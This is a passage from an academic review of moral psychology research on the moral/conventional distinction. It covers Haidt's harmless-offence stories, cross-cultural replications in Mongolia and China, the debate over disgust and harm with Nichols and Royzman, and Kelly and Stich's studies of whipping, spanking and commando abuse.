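The psychologist Jonathan Haidt tried to get round this problem by choosing acts that would offend people in both of the countries he studied, without hurting anyone, and then asking each participant whether anyone had been hurt. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, used five such stories, all set in private:

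- A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags.
- A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, and then doesn't because he is busy.
- A family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it.
- A brother and sister like to kiss each other passionately in a secret hiding place.
- A man buys a dead chicken every week, has sex with it, cooks it and eats it. (Only the adults heard this one.)

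For comparison, everyone also heard about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing, a boy who goes to school without the required uniform, and a man who eats all his food with his hands. After each story the interviewer asked how wrong the act was and why, whether it had hurt anyone, and whether it would bother the participant to see it. The two important questions came last. The interviewer asked whether somebody should stop or punish the person. The interviewer then described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs are OK or one of them is bad.

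The son's broken promise is a poor choice for this purpose. Nucci and Turiel had their judge in Santa Cruz classify broken promises as moral events, so a domain theorist would expect people to condemn this one. The other four stories don't have this problem.

The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia, in Porto Alegre, a prosperous city in the far south of Brazil, and in Recife, a much poorer city in the north-east. Each city supplied four groups of thirty: richer and poorer adults aged 19 to 26, and richer and poorer children aged 10 to 12. The richer adults were university students. The researchers recruited the poorer adults outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia, at a night school in Recife, and among the maids and gardeners of student households in Porto Alegre. The groups therefore differed in much besides money. In Philadelphia, for example, all the richer participants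 were white and all the poorer ones were Black.

No group of adults saw significantly more harm in the stories than any other. Adults named a victim other than the person who did the act in only 13% of cases, though a majority thought of some possible harm in the story about the siblings. The table gives the percentage of adults who said that one country's custom was bad, a response the researchers call "universalizing" a judgment.

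| Adults | Pushing a boy off a swing | No school uniform | Eating with hands | The five offensive stories | The same five, counting only answers where the participant said that nobody was hurt and that the act would bother them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 83% | 40% | 37% | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, students | 50% | 14% | 7% | 26% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 87% | 20% | 50% | 64% | 79% |
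| Porto Alegre, students | 60% | 13% | 3% | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 87% | 10% | 23% | 63% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, students | 67% | 7% | 3% | 14% | 10% |

The last column is the answer to Turiel because it leaves out everyone who mentioned a victim. If people reported their beliefs accurately, what they believed about who gets hurt can't explain the differences in that column. In the remaining cases, poorer Philadelphians universalized their condemnation 60% of the time, and students in the same city 10%.

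### Class, city and tolerance

Haidt and his colleagues had expected differences between cities, and the size of the class difference surprised them. They reported no standardized effect sizes, but their F statistics are enough to calculate partial eta squared, the share of the variation that one factor accounts for once the others are set aside. For adults' universalizing, it is about 0.24 for class and about 0.02 for city. College students in Philadelphia had more in common with Brazilian students than with their poorer neighbours, which is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from studies of undergraduates.

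Class mattered more than city only among the adults, though the result is usually summarized without that restriction. For the children's universalizing, the same calculation gives about 0.23 for class and 0.27 for city. On whether to stop or punish the person, the figure was much higher for city (0.32) than for class (0.12). The richer children of Recife, who presumably had much the same prospects as the students, universalized 82% of the offensive stories, compared with 25% for the richer children of Philadelphia.

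The question about two countries may measure reluctance to criticize foreign customs as well as moral judgment. Half the students in Recife, and a third of those in Philadelphia, declined to call a country's custom bad when the custom was pushing children off swings. They had probably learned not to criticize other countries, rather than thinking the push was a matter of etiquette, and this habit would lower their rate of condemnation for every story. Haidt and colleagues allow for this by measuring the gap between a participant's answer about the push and the answers about the offensive stories. The gap is wider for students than for poorer adults in all three cities (51 points against 24 in Philadelphia, 31 against 23 in Porto Alegre, 24 against 13 in Recife). A class difference therefore remains, but it is modest outside Philadelphia.

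Haidt and colleagues also compared how well seeing harm in an act and being bothered by it predicted condemnation. Among the three student groups and the richer Philadelphia children, people's answers about harm matched their answers about whether the act was universally wrong in 66% of cases, while their answers about being bothered matched in 55%. Among the seven groups who mostly condemned the acts, the figures were 56% for harm and 70% for being bothered. The Philadelphia students said that 65% of the stories would bother them, compared with 61% for the poorer adults of Recife, but apparently they didn't regard being bothered as a reason to call something wrong.

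The children of Recife produced the result most damaging to the test itself. The interviewers had prepared all the children by teaching them that some foreign customs are fine and others, such as slavery, are bad. Even so, 87% of the poorer Recife children said that going without the uniform was universally wrong, and 80% said the same of eating with one's hands. As a group they made no statistically reliable distinction between these acts and the push. It is easier to believe that many of them wanted to show a visiting adult how good they were than that eleven-year-olds in Recife lack a distinction American four-year-olds have, as a strict reading of the result implies. The researchers had suspected this motive in pilot interviews, and they replaced six children in Recife who wouldn't say that it was perfectly OK for a girl to go for a walk dressed in blue.

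### Punishment instead of permission

Haidt's study has a flaw that domain theorists would notice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and his colleagues asked about punishment, which Turiel's group refuses to use as a criterion, but not about authority, which the group insists on using. Haidt's team never asked whether eating the dog would be all right if someone in charge permitted it.

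The domain theorists are right about punishment, as Haidt's own figures show. Among poorer adults in Philadelphia, 83% wanted somebody to stop or punish the boy without a uniform, yet only 10% thought going without one was universally wrong. But the case against Turiel doesn't depend on the punishment question, since the table above uses only the question about two countries.

The missing authority question is a bigger problem. Nucci and Turiel's findings with Orthodox Jewish children had already shown that authority independence and generalizability do not always occur together, so Haidt's participants might have met one criterion and not the other. The question about a foreign country where people often eat dogs partly tests authority independence, because such a country presumably allows it. But someone who disapproves of foreigners' customs might still accept a ruling from her own priest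 or government that the act is permissible.

### A flag in Ulan Bator, spitting in Shenyang

*Are there different moral domains?* (Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa, 2016) combines Turiel's two criteria with Haidt's question about harm. In the study, 266 students in the Mongolian capital each read two stories. Those who thought an act wrong then said whether it would still be wrong if an authority they trusted and respected said otherwise, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. All the students were also asked whether the act had hurt anybody, physically or psychologically, and whether it had been unfair to anybody. The last column of the table covers the students who gave the moral pattern and answered the questions about harm and unfairness.

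| Story | Students who read it | Gave the moral pattern | Of these, said it was neither harmful nor unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punching a stranger for fun | 43 | 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Cleaning the toilet with an old Mongolian flag | 42 | 34 | 14 of 30 |
| Using a picture of the Dalai Lama for archery practice | 42 | 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Eating one's own dog after a car has killed it | 47 | 25 | 3 of 23 |
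| Relieving oneself in an empty Buddhist temple | 47 | 29 | 3 of 28 |
| Eating noodles with one's hands at school | 41 | 18 | 13 of 17 |
| Calling a new professor by the informal "you" | 41 | 23 | 6 of 23 |

Some of these students gave the full moral pattern, by Turiel's own criteria, for acts that they themselves called neither harmful nor unfair. His definition rules that out. There were not many such students, though, and the famous examples turn out to be the weak ones. Nearly everyone who condemned the dog's owner or the man in the temple in the moral way also said that the act was harmful or unfair to somebody. The flag looks much better for Haidt, but Berniūnas and colleagues warn that some students may have pictured a Mongolian abroad, still using the Mongolian flag. The noodles are the clearest case, and they were supposed to be the conventional item. (Across all the stories, students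 who thought an act unfair were slightly more likely to give the moral pattern for it, with a correlation of 0.15. For harm the correlation was 0.08, which wasn't statistically significant.)

In the next study, Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) gave 566 students in Shenyang, China, three stories each from a set of 21. Some stories described violations of *wenming*, or cultured behaviour, which a Western researcher would classify as breaches of manners. Among the students who read each story, 87% gave the moral pattern for spitting and 67% for cursing, compared with 72% for cheating in an exam and 58% for hitting with a ruler. Only 5% gave it for revealing clothes, and most of the stories about disloyalty, disrespect and impurity, which the researchers had taken from American lists, did not reliably produce it.

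This is good evidence that people in China draw the line between morals and manners in a different place, but it doesn't show that they moralize harmless acts. The students rated each act for several possible faults on a scale from 1 to 7. Spitting scored 4.6 for causing suffering and 5.7 for being unfair or disregarding others' interests, both above the midpoint. It scored highest, 6.5, for being uncultured. Across all the stories, that rating best predicted the moral pattern, and harm came second. A domain theorist could reply that spitting spreads disease and that the students knew it.

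Language may be part of the reason. Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius, in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, found that the behaviours Americans typically call "immoral" and "uncultured" differ much more than the behaviours Chinese speakers typically call *bu daode* and *bu wenming*. A later comparison of three countries, *Moralization East and West*, used Turiel's two criteria and found that Chinese participants strongly moralized uncultured behaviour, while Americans and Lithuanians did not. The test's writers therefore need to know which cultures treat their conventional items as conventions. An American interviewer who used spitting as a clear example of a convention would mark most of these Chinese students wrong.

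### Victims that people supply themselves

Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward gave the most radical reply to Haidt, in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014). They argue that people understand every immoral act through the same mental template, in which one person intends harm and another suffers it. When a story mentions only the first person, the mind fills in the second. Berniūnas and colleagues quote their claim that this template compels "the mind to perceive victims even when they are objectively absent".

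If this is right, people who condemn an act always see harm in it, and Haidt's careful attempt to write stories without victims largely failed because his participants supplied their own. Some of them plainly did. A few adults said that the flag itself was harmed. One child, struggling to explain what was wrong with cleaning the bathroom with it, suggested that the rags might clog the drain.

Haidt interpreted that child the opposite way. He and his colleagues proposed that people can condemn an act first and then look for a victim, citing harm to justify their judgment. They compared this with experiments by Paul Rozin, in which people refused to drink juice that had had a cockroach in it. People still refused when told that the cockroach was sterile, so the health risk can't have been their whole reason.

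Both sides expect people who condemn an act to name victims, so counting the victims they name won't settle the matter. A better test would be to change people's beliefs about harm and see whether their condemnation changes too. Whether the belief in harm leads to the condemnation or follows it also matters for what the moral pattern shows about grasping a concept. A person who condemns the flag-cutter because she thinks veterans will suffer bases her judgment on harm, as Ben does when he condemns pushing. If she condemns the act first and only then imagines suffering veterans, her judgment doesn't rest on harm, even though her answer mentions it.

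The Mongolian students' answers are hard to reconcile with the template. Of the seventeen who condemned eating noodles by hand in the fully moral way, thirteen said, when asked directly, that it had not hurt or been unfair to anyone. Gray's side can reply that the students automatically perceived a victim and then denied it on reflection. That may be true, but it means no longer treating participants' own reports as evidence, and Turiel's interviewers also rely on such reports when a child says "he got hurt".

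### Incest, and a decision about a word

Turiel had met the same problem in his own data. In 1991 he, Hildebrandt and Wainryb published interviews with American high school and college students about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest, which they called nonprototypical issues. They used killing and rape as the clear moral cases. Much of what they found fitted the reply to Shweder. Students who objected to abortion usually cited harm to the unborn child, and those who disagreed with them presumably didn't think abortion caused that harm.

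Incest fitted the moral–conventional distinction less well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a substantial number of students gave the answers typical of moral violations, saying that it was not all right, that it would be wrong in other countries too, and that its wrongness didn't depend on law or practice. But they typically justified these answers by appealing to custom, or to what is psychologically normal or fixed by biology or religion, and not to harm, justice or rights.

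Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, describe the same monograph very differently. They report that 53% of the students thought incest should be legal in the United States, and 68% that it should be legal in another country. They say that even devout Catholic high school students tended not to think it was wrong where it was permitted. Part of the conflict may come from the word "legal", since many people think adultery is wrong but should be legal. A sizeable minority of the students may also have condemned incest everywhere. The claim about the Catholic students is harder to reconcile with the encyclopedia's account.

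Turiel and his colleagues accepted that some of these judgments would count as moral by their own criteria. They chose not to call them moral, partly because they thought it "more precise to restrict 'moral' to prototypical judgments". That is a reasonable way to use the word, but ten years earlier Turiel had written, with Shweder and Much, that the meaning of "morality" is discovered, not stipulated. If a judgment that shows the moral pattern without a victim gets a different name, then no interview can disprove the claim that moral judgments concern harm, justice or rights, and we learn nothing from that claim about how people think.

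### Failing to imagine other rules

Royzman and colleagues offered a different defence, arguing that some people give the moral pattern for harmless acts because the questions are hard. They distinguished harms that don't depend on what anybody thinks, such as the pain of a tortured puppy, from harms that depend on people's expectations. Wearing pajamas to the office may cause trouble, but only while people there expect something else. To answer the question about pajamas correctly, a participant has to set aside what she knows about her own office and imagine one where everybody approves. The researchers thought less reflective people would be worse at this.

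The researchers measured reflection with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short mathematical puzzles that each invite a quick wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Almost 700 American adults, recruited online, completed the two studies. As predicted, people with lower scores were more likely to say that acts such as wearing pajamas to work, or sexual intimacy between consenting adult siblings, would be wrong whatever society thought of them. Political orientation, age and education didn't fully account for the association.

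The researchers then suggested that the class differences in Haidt's study came from the poorer participants' "cognitive limitations", since other work had linked poverty to impaired cognitive performance. They didn't test this, though they could have given richer and poorer people both the puzzles and the stories and checked whether reflection explained the difference between the groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls for careful scepticism here, and Haidt's table gives a reason for it. If poorer Philadelphians couldn't imagine other rules, they should have universalized the school uniform, but only 10% did, against 7% of the students. They could imagine a different rule for the uniform, yet they still condemned eating the dog in every country. The explanation fits the results from Recife better, where poorer adults universalized the uniform far more often than students did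 (40% against 14%).

It's also unclear whether the puzzles measure what the explanation depends on. *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* presents evidence that people who do well on such tasks are not overriding a first intuition. Any difference in reflection may exist from the start, in which case high scorers might begin with a narrower idea of what is wrong.

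The siblings and the pajamas also need separate treatment. Royzman and colleagues assume that sibling incest is only contingently harmful, so on their account a participant who calls it wrong under any rules has failed to imagine the alternative. But she may have imagined it and concluded that a whole society can be wrong about incest. Moral judgments are supposed to take this form, and Haidt would say that she has made one. Nobody would defend the judgment about pajamas in this way. An adult who says that wearing pajamas to the office would be wrong even where everyone wears them has probably not managed to imagine an office without the rule, and her mistake is very little evidence about whether she understands what is wrong with theft.

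## Spitting in a glass: is the pattern produced by harm or by disgust?

Several of Haidt's harmless taboo violations are disgusting, and the people who condemned them may have been reacting to the disgust rather than to any victim. In *Norms with feeling* (2002), Nichols built a theory of the whole moral/conventional task on this possibility. He proposed that the task separates rules backed by strong feeling from rules people follow without much feeling. Rules against hurting others are in the first group because most people dislike seeing someone suffer, but other feelings, such as disgust, could put other rules there too.

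The theory has two parts. Children learn rules from their parents and others, about hitting and stealing but also about clothes, table manners and talking in class. Nichols calls this stock of rules a normative theory. People treat a rule as more than a convention when the act it forbids would upset them even if there were no rule. Both parts are needed. Seeing a girl trip and cry is upsetting, but tripping breaks no rule. Wearing pajamas to school does break one, but people treat that rule as a convention because the thought of breaking it upsets hardly anybody.

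Nichols therefore has less trouble than Turiel with the step from "he's crying" to "people ought not to hit". Somebody has taught the child the rule, so she doesn't have to work it out. Nichols needs her feelings for the victim only to explain why she treats this rule differently from the one about pajamas.

### A host who permits it

Nichols used disgust to test the theory on rules that don't seem to protect anyone. In his first experiment, participants read the stock cases, such as one child hitting another or a child wearing pajamas to school, along with stories about disgusting acts. In one, Bill, a guest at a dinner party, spits into his glass of water and then drinks it. The water is his own, so nobody else seems to have grounds for complaint. For the permission question, the hosts took the teacher's place. Participants judged whether it would be OK for Bill to do this if the hosts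 had announced before the party that anyone at their table could spit in their food or drink.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants' judgments about the disgusting behaviour resembled their judgments about hitting and differed from those about pajamas. But the reason they gave was disgust, not harm. A researcher who counts an appeal to harm, justice or rights as part of the moral pattern would therefore say that the spitting story didn't produce that pattern.

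The resemblance was also limited because American college students in Nichols's paper judged a breach of etiquette (presumably a disgusting one) to be authority-independent but not generalizable. The encyclopedia therefore lists the paper among the few studies that don't fit Turiel's scheme. Orthodox Jewish children gave the same combination for religious rules. The students' result is awkward for Nichols as well as for Turiel. A student who feels sick at the thought of Bill's glass should feel just as sick if Bill is in another country, so a judgment based on her disgust should apply there too.

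If disgust makes the hosts' permission irrelevant, people who aren't easily disgusted should judge spitting much as they judge pajamas. Nichols tested this in a second experiment, in which participants judged the stories as before and then completed a questionnaire on their sensitivity to disgust. High scorers rated the disgusting behaviour as significantly more serious, and low scorers were more likely to say that whether it was acceptable depended on the authorities. This is better evidence for the theory than the first experiment because it links people's answers about permission to their own sensitivity to disgust.

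### The other guests

Nichols chose the spitting story for its lack of victims. Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron objected in 2009 that he had never asked his participants whether Bill's behaviour affected anyone, although Haidt had shown almost ten years earlier why a researcher should ask. When Royzman and his colleagues repeated the experiment with that question added, 71% of their participants said that Bill had negatively affected the other guests. These participants were also more likely than the rest to say that his behaviour wouldn't be permissible even if the host allowed it.

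"Negatively affected" is a loose standard for harm, though, since Bill affects the other guests mainly by disgusting them. Disgust is still part of the explanation, but it is now the guests' disgust rather than the participant's. That difference matters considerably to the test. A participant who won't let Bill spit because the others would feel sick is thinking about how Bill's spitting affects other people, as Ben does when he condemns a push, while one who objects because the idea revolts her is not.

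The guests' reactions would also explain the odd result about other countries. Even if the hosts permit Bill to spit, the woman opposite him will still gag, so the harm remains. In a country where everybody spits in their water, she probably wouldn't mind. Someone who judges by her discomfort should therefore think spitting is wrong even with the hosts' permission but acceptable in that country, as the college students did.

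Royzman, Leeman and Baron's other objection was that Nichols's participants answered the questionnaire just after judging the disgusting stories, and those judgments might have influenced how squeamish they said they were. In their second experiment, Royzman's team gave the questionnaire two weeks before the stories. Disgust sensitivity then no longer correlated with whether people thought the behaviour would be wrong under other circumstances.

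They measured this with several questions, including whether the act would be wrong if no social norm forbade it and whether it would be wrong in a country where people thought it was OK. They call a person's judgment socially transcendent if her condemnation stays the same through all these suppositions, so the term combines authority independence and generalizability. They argued that social transcendence is the fundamental component of the task. In their data it correlated with ratings of how much harm the act was doing, but not with disgust sensitivity. They found much the same for incest between siblings. *When sentimental rules collide* (Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman, 2011) summarizes the earlier paper as finding that considerations of harm were the best predictors for both acts.

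Combining the criteria makes sense if, as Southwood holds, both questions test whether a judgment rests on a social practice. But it hides mixed answers, which Nichols's students seem to have given about spitting. If disgust affects only the answer about the host, a score that also includes the answer about other countries will make the effect harder to see. The failure to find a correlation is therefore weaker evidence than the flaw in Nichols's timing.

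The harm ratings came from the same people who were judging the act, so they can't show whether the perceived harm or the condemnation came first. Royzman and his co-authors cite 1992 fieldwork by Madden that comes closer. Madden asked Hindu priests to suppose that the deeds of the living don't affect the souls of the dead. Those who were willing to suppose this tended to say that the behaviour was no longer wrong. So for those priests, at least, the condemnation depended on the belief about souls, as Turiel had argued against Shweder. The priests who refused may have been the ones whose condemnation didn't depend on harm.

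### A law for robots

Royzman, Leeman and Baron then suggested that people are born with a "hard-wired proto-prohibition" like Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids the robots in his stories to harm a human being, even if a human orders them to. Children would still learn particular rules from those around them, but the built-in prohibition would mark any rule about how people affect one another's welfare as one that no authority can lift.

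Royzman's team propose a theory close to Nichols's. In both, a child learns rules from other people, and something else leads the child to treat a few of them as special. Nichols thinks this is a feeling, and Royzman's team think it is an innate prohibition on harm. Their experiments give some reason to think that harm, rather than disgust, produces the pattern. They give hardly any reason to think the prohibition is innate, because the participants were students, who had had some twenty years to learn that hurting people is different from breaking a rule of etiquette.

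A third explanation appeals to neither disgust nor harm. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, defend a model that Stich had developed with Chandra Sripada. On this model, people have an innate mechanism that absorbs whatever norms their community enforces by punishment, about food, sex or burial as readily as about injury. Once a person has absorbed a norm, she wants to comply with it and to punish those who don't, regardless of what any institution says. If the norm against spitting at the table is of this kind, that would explain why people don't think a host can suspend it. The model allows that people also follow other rules, out of prudence or fear of what others will think, without absorbing them as norms. It therefore needs an independent way to tell the two kinds of rule apart. Punishment alone doesn't distinguish them, since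 schools punish children for breaking the dress code, yet children readily agree that the school could drop it.

### When disgust and sympathy conflict

By 2011, Royzman and his co-authors thought that research with the moral/conventional task had reached "something of a standoff". They were referring to the spitting results and to conflicting studies of people with psychopathic traits, who respond weakly to others' distress. So they tried giving people a story in which two rules conflict, one backed by disgust and the other by sympathy.

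In one of Royzman and colleagues' examples, Meg is hiking with her twin brother Dave. A rare medical condition will probably paralyse her from the waist down unless he has sex with her. He refuses because he thinks it would be deeply immoral, and she is paralysed. Royzman and colleagues reasoned that, on Nichols's theory, the rule backed by the stronger feeling should prevail. Readers who are easily disgusted but have little sympathy should then side with Dave, and readers with the opposite temperament should think he ought to have helped her. In three studies, neither people's general tendency to feel these emotions nor how strongly they felt them about the case predicted their answers. The best predictor was how they assessed the downsides of each course of action.

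The result is strong evidence against the view that people settle moral questions by following their strongest feeling. It is weaker evidence against Nichols, because the researchers acknowledge that his account doesn't directly address dilemmas and that they had to derive its prediction themselves. He could say that feeling explains why people don't treat either rule as a mere convention, and that people then compare the consequences of breaking each. The story of Meg and Dave also doesn't test whether a host can make spitting acceptable.

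### What a pass would mean

If Nichols is right, a participant who rejects the hosts' permission has shown that she knows a rule and that breaking it upsets her, but she may not understand what makes the act wrong. With hitting, the feeling and the understanding will often go together, because she feels sympathy for the victim. When two children agree to shove each other into a pile of leaves and nobody cries, she has no such feeling and no reason to object. But with Bill's glass, she is upset by the saliva. She rejects permission for both hitting and spitting, so her answer can't show whether she was responding to a victim.

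Nichols's result is also a problem for his own argument against Gibbard, which requires that four-year-olds who pass the test are making moral judgments. If adults give similar answers about table manners, Gibbard can reply that passing shows only that the children have strong feelings about some rules. Nichols could insist that the adults' judgments about spitting are also moral, but then the test detects a much broader kind of judgment than Turiel meant to study.

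If Royzman's team are right, the answers can show that a participant judges by harm, provided the interviewer finds out what harm she sees in the act. An interviewer who classed spitting as a breach of etiquette and never asked about the guests would wrongly conclude that many participants confuse manners with morals, when they are judging Bill as they would judge anyone who makes other people suffer. So a test should ask Haidt's question about who was hurt for every act, including those the researchers consider conventional.

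The two accounts lead to different expectations in some cases:

| Case | If disgust produces the answer | If perceived harm produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bill spits at dinner and the hosts allow it; the participant is easily disgusted | Still wrong | Still wrong, if she thinks the other guests suffer |
| The same dinner; the participant is hardly ever disgusted | OK | Still wrong, if she thinks the other guests suffer |
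| Bill spits in his glass at home, alone | Wrong, if the thought disgusts her and she has learned a rule against it | OK |

Both teams compared people like those in the first two rows and got opposite results. The third row would be a clearer test, because when Bill is alone his behaviour can't make any other guest feel sick.

### Disgust as a reason for being harsh about everything

More recent studies have mostly measured how severely people condemn an act, not whether they think permission would make it acceptable. They do help to explain what a disgust questionnaire measures. People who are more sensitive to disgust make harsher moral judgments, and in four studies reported in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, Landy and Piazza found that their other evaluations were also more extreme, including their judgments of breaches of convention, imprudent behaviour, competence and aesthetic quality.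 Sensitivity to many other feelings also predicted moral judgments. Nichols's high scorers may therefore have rated spitting as more serious partly because they rate everything more extremely. That explanation works less well for their answers about permission, which concerned what authorities can do, not how bad spitting is.

*Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity* reports that people who are more disgusted by body odours judge violations of purity more harshly. Participants rated each act for both moral wrongness and inappropriateness, and body-odour disgust was more closely related to the wrongness ratings. The researchers argue from this that such people aren't just put off by anything weird, though they concede that some participants may have taken "inappropriate" to mean "morally wrong".

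*Harm mediates the disgust immorality link* reports results closer to Royzman's. Across acts that included gay marriage, various sex acts and blasphemy, controlling for perceived harm often completely removed the association between disgust and condemnation. Anger and the act's weirdness also helped predict moral judgments. Like Royzman's harm ratings, though, these statistics don't show whether the perceived harm or the condemnation came first.

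Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, reviewed the evidence on emotion in general, including work on disgust and on the moral/conventional task. He found no compelling case that moral judgment requires emotion or that emotion is enough to produce it. He adds that even if both claims were true, moral judgments might not consist of emotions. In *Feeling and thinking*, a University of Alabama thesis, participants judged disgusting scenarios and completed questionnaires on moral development and disgust sensitivity. The level of a person's moral thinking affected how emotion influenced the distinction between morality and convention. If that holds up, disgust may produce the pattern in some participants and harm in others.

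Two other papers complicate the choice between harm and disgust. In *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* (2026), people generally saw harm norms as the most internalized of the moral norms, meaning that others follow them for their own sake and not to protect their reputation. But the differences between kinds of norm didn't match a sharp boundary between the moral and the social. Piazza (2017) proposes that people use "disgustingness" to classify violations, separately from harm and injustice, and that they judge whether an act could disgust people, not whether they feel disgusted themselves. On that view, a participant could object to Bill's spitting without feeling sick or thinking that he had harmed anyone. Neither Nichols's questionnaire nor a question about who was hurt would reveal her reason, but she could give it if the interviewer asked why she objected.

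## Whipping a sailor: harmful acts that people excuse by time, place or authority

Nearly every harmful act used in research with the moral/conventional task could happen in a playground. The first studies were of young children, and researchers kept using the same kind of story with adults, even imprisoned murderers. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, noticed that psychologists had tested a widening range of harmless acts, but nobody knew how people would answer the criterion questions about the harm that adults do to one another.

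The team had some reason to expect that time, place or authority would affect how people judged harmful acts. Work on moral relativism by the philosophers Bernard Williams and Gilbert Harman suggested that people might not extend rules against slavery or corporal punishment to distant cultures and periods. And in public arguments about the detainees at Guantanamo Bay, many people seemed to think harsh treatment was acceptable if the right authority approved it.

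### Nine pairs of stories

The researchers wrote an online questionnaire, the "Four Minute Morality Survey", and advertised it on Craigslist and on websites that list psychology experiments. It was completed without payment by 1,635 adults. Their average age was 28, and about one in six lived outside the United States. Each read one pair of stories that differed in time, place or what the authorities allowed. After each story they answered two questions: whether it was OK for the person to act as they did, and how bad the behaviour was on a scale from 0 to 9.

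The best-known pair of stories concerns a drunken sailor. In the first, Mr. Williams, an officer on a cargo ship 300 years ago, finds a sailor drunk when he should be on watch, and gives him five lashes once he has sobered up. In the story, no law at the time forbids whipping, and almost everyone thinks it an appropriate punishment. In the second, Mr. Adams does the same thing in 2004 to a drunk sailor who should have been monitoring the radar.

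Six other pairs of scenarios vary whether the authorities allow the act. In one, a third-grade teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children, and the law and her principal either forbid spanking or allow it. In another, Sergeant Anderson trains commandos by staging interrogations in which he threatens and physically abuses them, often leaving bruises or injuries that last a week or more. The Pentagon and his superiors either have prohibited this or accept it.

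The table shows how many participants said that each act was OK. The figures for whipping then and now, and the reasoning behind the last column, come from a later paper, *On the Morality of Harm* by Stich, Fessler and Kelly. Each participant judged both versions, so the share who changed their answer is at least the difference between the two percentages.

| Act | Said it was OK in the more lenient setting | Said it was OK in the stricter setting | Changed their answer (at least) |
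|---|---|---|---|
| Whipping a drunken sailor | about 50% (300 years ago) | about 10% (2004) | about 40% |
| Abusing commandos in training | 58% (permitted) | 9% (forbidden) | 49% |
| Hitting | 52% (permitted) | 14% (forbidden) | 38% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% (permitted) | 5% (forbidden) | 39% |
| Whipping | 22% (permitted) | 6% (forbidden) | 16% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% (permitted) | 1% (forbidden) | 14% |
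| Pulling hair | 14% (permitted) | 4% (forbidden) | 10% |
| Keeping slaves | 11% (ancient Greece and Rome) | 7% (the American South) | 4% |
| Eating part of a dead relative at a funeral | 74% (a foreign culture) | 56% (Northern California) | 18% |

The results differ greatly from row to row. Most participants accepted the abuse of trainees when the Pentagon had approved it, but at least 85% rejected the abuse of a prisoner even when it was permitted. Kelly and colleagues call the difference for slavery dramatic, although it is four percentage points. Almost nine in ten participants condemned slavery in ancient Greece and Rome, so on this item people generalized their judgment largely as Turiel's theory predicts.

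The funeral pair describes no harm. The researchers used it to test Nichols's theory that strong feeling leads people to treat a rule as more than a convention. If eating a relative revolts people, they should condemn it everywhere, yet participants were more lenient towards foreigners. But more than half of them said it was OK even in California. Nichols thinks people treat an act as more than a breach of convention when it both breaks a rule and upsets them, and many of these participants apparently recognized no rule that the mourners were breaking.

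The order in which people read the two versions affected their answers in all but three scenarios, and Kelly and colleagues said it wasn't clear how to interpret this. The percentages in the table average over both orders. They are good evidence that context matters but weaker evidence of how many people hold a settled view that, for example, whipping was acceptable in 1700.

### Failing the test while caring about the victim

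Haidt's flag-cutters and Nichols's dinner guest cast doubt on the claim that only harm, injustice or violated rights produce the moral pattern. Kelly and colleagues disputed the converse claim that harming people always produces it. Turiel's account needs both claims, and so does a test of understanding, but for a different reason. If the first claim is false, somebody can pass the test without thinking of a victim, and if the second is false, somebody can think of the victim and still fail.

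About half of the people who read the story of Sergeant Anderson say that it is wrong for him to abuse his trainees against orders but OK if the Pentagon allows it. They judge a harmful act the way a four-year-old judges wearing pajamas, as wrong only when an authority forbids it. An interviewer who treats such answers as a sign of a missing moral concept would have to say that all of these people lack one.

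He may have reasons that a child judging pajamas doesn't have. Trainees who join an elite unit known for rough interrogations have arguably agreed to them, but that is less plausible when the Pentagon has banned the practice. In the story, most people in the military also believed the exercise would help trainees later in their careers. If he takes the Pentagon's approval as a sign that they were right, he is weighing the bruises against a benefit. The ruling changes the facts that matter to someone concerned about harm, as traffic law does for driving on the left in France.

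Or he may never have objected to the bruises. Someone who condemns Anderson only for disobeying his superiors will stop condemning him when the order is removed. Stich and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and said they had designed some of the stories with it in mind. They wanted to refute the claim that people give the moral pattern for any act they regard as both a transgression and harmful, whatever their reason for regarding it as a transgression.

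### What were the participants objecting to?

*The morality of harm* (Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza, 2009) proposes that people judge a harmful act to be wrong everywhere, and wrong whatever the authorities say, if they see it as an injustice or a violation of somebody's rights. A participant who sees no injustice in authorized commando training therefore doesn't contradict the hypothesis. Sousa and colleagues repeated part of the study in modified form and considered participants' explanations of their answers. They concluded that both the judgments and the explanations largely confirmed their hypothesis.

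They also objected that Kelly's team had published only totals, when the question was how many individuals condemned the first version and accepted the second. The comparison below gives that share for each study, using the figures Stich and colleagues cite.

| Scenario | Kelly and colleagues | Sousa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whipping, now and 300 years ago | 41% | 16% |
| Whipping, forbidden and permitted | 17.5% | 3% |
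| Slavery | 5% | 0% |

The two studies got identical percentages for the commando training and nearly identical ones for the prisoner. Stich and colleagues suggested that the differences might be due to the replication's smaller samples, which were between a fifth and a sixth of the size of theirs. That is not a very good explanation. Percentages from samples of perhaps 30 to 40 people are unreliable, but they should err in both directions, and all three figures fell. The gap for the sailor is hard to attribute to chance even with so few people. The most famous result of 2007 is therefore one of the less stable ones, while the result for military training was replicated.

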